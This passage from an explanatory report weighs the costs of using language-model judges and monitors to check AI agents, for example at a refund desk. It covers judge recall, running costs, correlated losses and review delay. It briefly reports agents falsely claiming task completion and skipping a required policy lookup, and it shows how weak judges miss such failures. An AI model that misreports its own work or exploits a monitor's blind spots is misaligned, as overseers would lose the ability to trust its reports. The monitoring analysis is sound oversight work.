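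### Assumed and measured judges in cost models

All of these formulas can produce bad recommendations if the company guesses the judge's recall. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) provides an example. It describes a lightweight statistical monitor that watches an agent's steps and calls a judge only in selected cases. Dubey first assumed that the judge had 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. In simulations, the system detected about 83% as many failures as a judge that read every step, with 8% of the calls.

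Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), on 161 prompts. Its recall was 54.8% and its false-alarm rate was 5.2%. When the same simulations used those rates, the system still needed few calls, but the share of detection it achieved fell to 43%, much less than the company would have expected.

The same substitution at the refund desk would raise the monthly cost from $33,520 to $115,184. It would also change the policy for large refunds. A judge with 90% recall catches as many errors as people do when they read everything, so under the formula full human review would never be cheaper, however large the loss. With the measured rates, full review becomes cheaper when the loss per error exceeds about $1,070.

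*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on American food-assistance payments before they go out. In one approach, staff review the cases that a statistical model rates as most likely to contain an error. In another, a language model also flags specific discrepancies for them to check. Risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combination, which remained cheaper under a wide range of assumptions.

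However, Chohlas-Wood assumed how well the AI would perform. Among other things, it was assumed to flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file, with 80% of its flags being right. Staff took 5 minutes to check a flag and corrected 80% of the real errors. Without flags, they took 10 minutes to check one part of a case and had a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. With these figures, staff would correct about 7.7 flagged errors an hour. Without flags, they would correct errors in at most 3 parts an hour, and only if every part they checked contained one. If only 23% of flags were right, as at the refund desk, staff would correct about 2.2 flagged errors an hour instead of 7.7. A state should measure how accurate the flags are on its own cases before it relies on the sevenfold saving.

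### What judges cost to run

Judges' running costs are much easier to measure. The best figures come from two studies of older or mid-sized systems. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports the cost of judges that check database queries written by a language model. *Beyond Task Completion* by Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (not the paper by Cao and colleagues with the same main title) tests judges on three cloud-computing tasks. The tasks differ, so the table is only a rough guide.

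| Judge | Task | Cost per run | Cost of 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6 27B on rented hardware | Database queries | $0.0001 | $10 |
| GPT-4o mini | Database queries | $0.0004 | $40 |
| Claude Opus | Database queries | $0.03 | $3,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen and Opus together | Database queries | $0.031 | $3,100 |
| GPT-4o | Cloud tasks | $0.02 | $2,000 |
| GPT-4o as an agent | Cloud tasks | $0.32 | $31,900 |

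Every judge except the agent costs little compared with people's time. Disagreements among the panel's three judges send about 10% of cases to a person. At $4 each, those reviews would cost $40,000 for every 100,000 cases, nearly 13 times as much as running the panel. A company that picks the cheapest judge to save a few thousand dollars could easily lose more through extra false alarms or missed errors.

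The judge in the last row is an agent that designs tests for the working agent and inspects logs and records of its actions. Over the three tasks, this judge cost 16 times as much as an ordinary judge and took 62 times as long. At the refund desk, it would have to raise recall from 60% to 75%, catching about 150 more errors a month, to justify the extra $30,000.

The cheaper judge clearly missed problems, although Akshathala and colleagues did not measure either judge's recall. On the third task, it gave full marks for completion, safety and reasoning, but according to log checks, the agents completed the task in only a third of the runs and never looked up the policy before acting. The agent judge found a skipped policy check and a missed configuration lookup on the same task.

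Showing the judge only part of a run can also save money. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges detect false claims of completion in agents' reports. For one agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge reached an AUROC of 0.844 with the full run, 0.838 with the report and the last 30% of the run, and 0.761 with the report alone. Evidence about a false claim is often near the end of a run, but an eligibility check usually comes earlier, so a refund desk that cut its runs this way might remove the step the judge needs to see.

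Trying a cheap judge before an expensive one helps little when both make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language-model judges repeated a cheaper judge's wrong verdict 242 times out of 252.

### Rare, large and correlated losses

Every error in the refund example costs the same, but a few very large errors can account for much of the total cost. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 errors in an average month cost $100 each and one costs $100,000. The average is still about $200. But if the large errors occur independently, 37% of months will have none, and a company that used one of those months to estimate its average loss per error would get $100.

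The judge's recall can also be misleading. If it catches 60% of errors but always misses the large one, it prevents only 30% of the losses, and the monthly cost would be about $152,000 instead of $92,000. The company therefore needs to know what share of the money at risk the judge protects, and it can learn this only from examples of large errors.

Lonkar recommends separate limits for critical errors, such as a wrong amount or a lost minus sign, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for them. A system that turned $1,250.00 into $12,500.00 would fail even if it read every other character correctly. The limit should apply to the upper end of the error rate's uncertainty range, because finding no critical errors in a test doesn't prove that the system never makes them.

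Errors can also cluster in one month. An average error rate of 1% over a year could mean 0.5% for eleven months and 6.5% in the twelfth, after a faulty update. If the judge's recall stayed at 60%, it would miss 2,600 errors in the bad month, at a cost of $520,000. It would also flag 5,770 runs, about two and a half times as many as in any other month, so reviewers might fall behind when the company most needed them.

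The harm from a repeated fault depends on why the judge misses errors. If the judge has an independent 60% chance of catching each repetition, it will miss all of the first five only about 1% of the time, and the company can fix the cause after the first catch. If it doesn't recognise that kind of fault at all, it will miss every repetition. An overall recall of 60% is compatible with either case.

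The loss from one more error may also depend on how many errors there have already been. Under a 2025 federal law, American states will have to pay at least 5% of their food-assistance benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Chohlas-Wood explains that this could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year from October 2027. Correcting a few more errors could therefore be worth far more than the payments involved to a state just above the limit, but would avoid no penalty for a state well below it.

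Expected cost is a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million adds only $10 to the expected cost of a run, but the loss could bankrupt the company. Limiting the loss directly would be safer, for example by having ordinary code block any refund above a fixed amount until a person approves it.

### Delay and actions that no one can undo

The $92,320 total assumes that the company catches errors before it pays. If the judge reads each run after payment, catching an error saves only the money the company can get back. The total rises to $152,320 if the company recovers half of that money, and to $212,320 if it recovers none, which is more than the total without checking. Leaving aside what the company learns about its agent, the judge pays for itself only if the company can recover at least about 10% of the money lost to the errors it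 catches.

Checking before payment avoids this problem but makes customers wait. A judge may take only a few seconds, but a flagged refund has to wait for a person. The refund desk would delay 1,980 correct refunds a month, and if each delay cost $10 in lost goodwill, the total would rise by $19,800. Lonkar also warns that queues can make a review come too late, even if the review itself takes little staff time.

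Even a few seconds matter for some systems. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports the effect of adding a language-model reviewer to a program that detects ransomware, malicious software that locks files for a ransom. The reviewer doubled the average cost of analysis and raised the F1 score by only 0.0041. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 23 seconds with the reviewer, compared with at least 0.2 seconds without it.

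When an action is still reversible, the company may not need a person to review it. Dubey used ordinary code to check agents' totals against the tool results. If a run failed a check, Dubey sent it back to an earlier step and told the agent which check it had failed. Over 120 runs, this raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without spoiling any correct runs, and it added about one model call per run. At the refund desk, a retry like this would cost far less than a $4 review, but only if the check came before the agent issued the refund.
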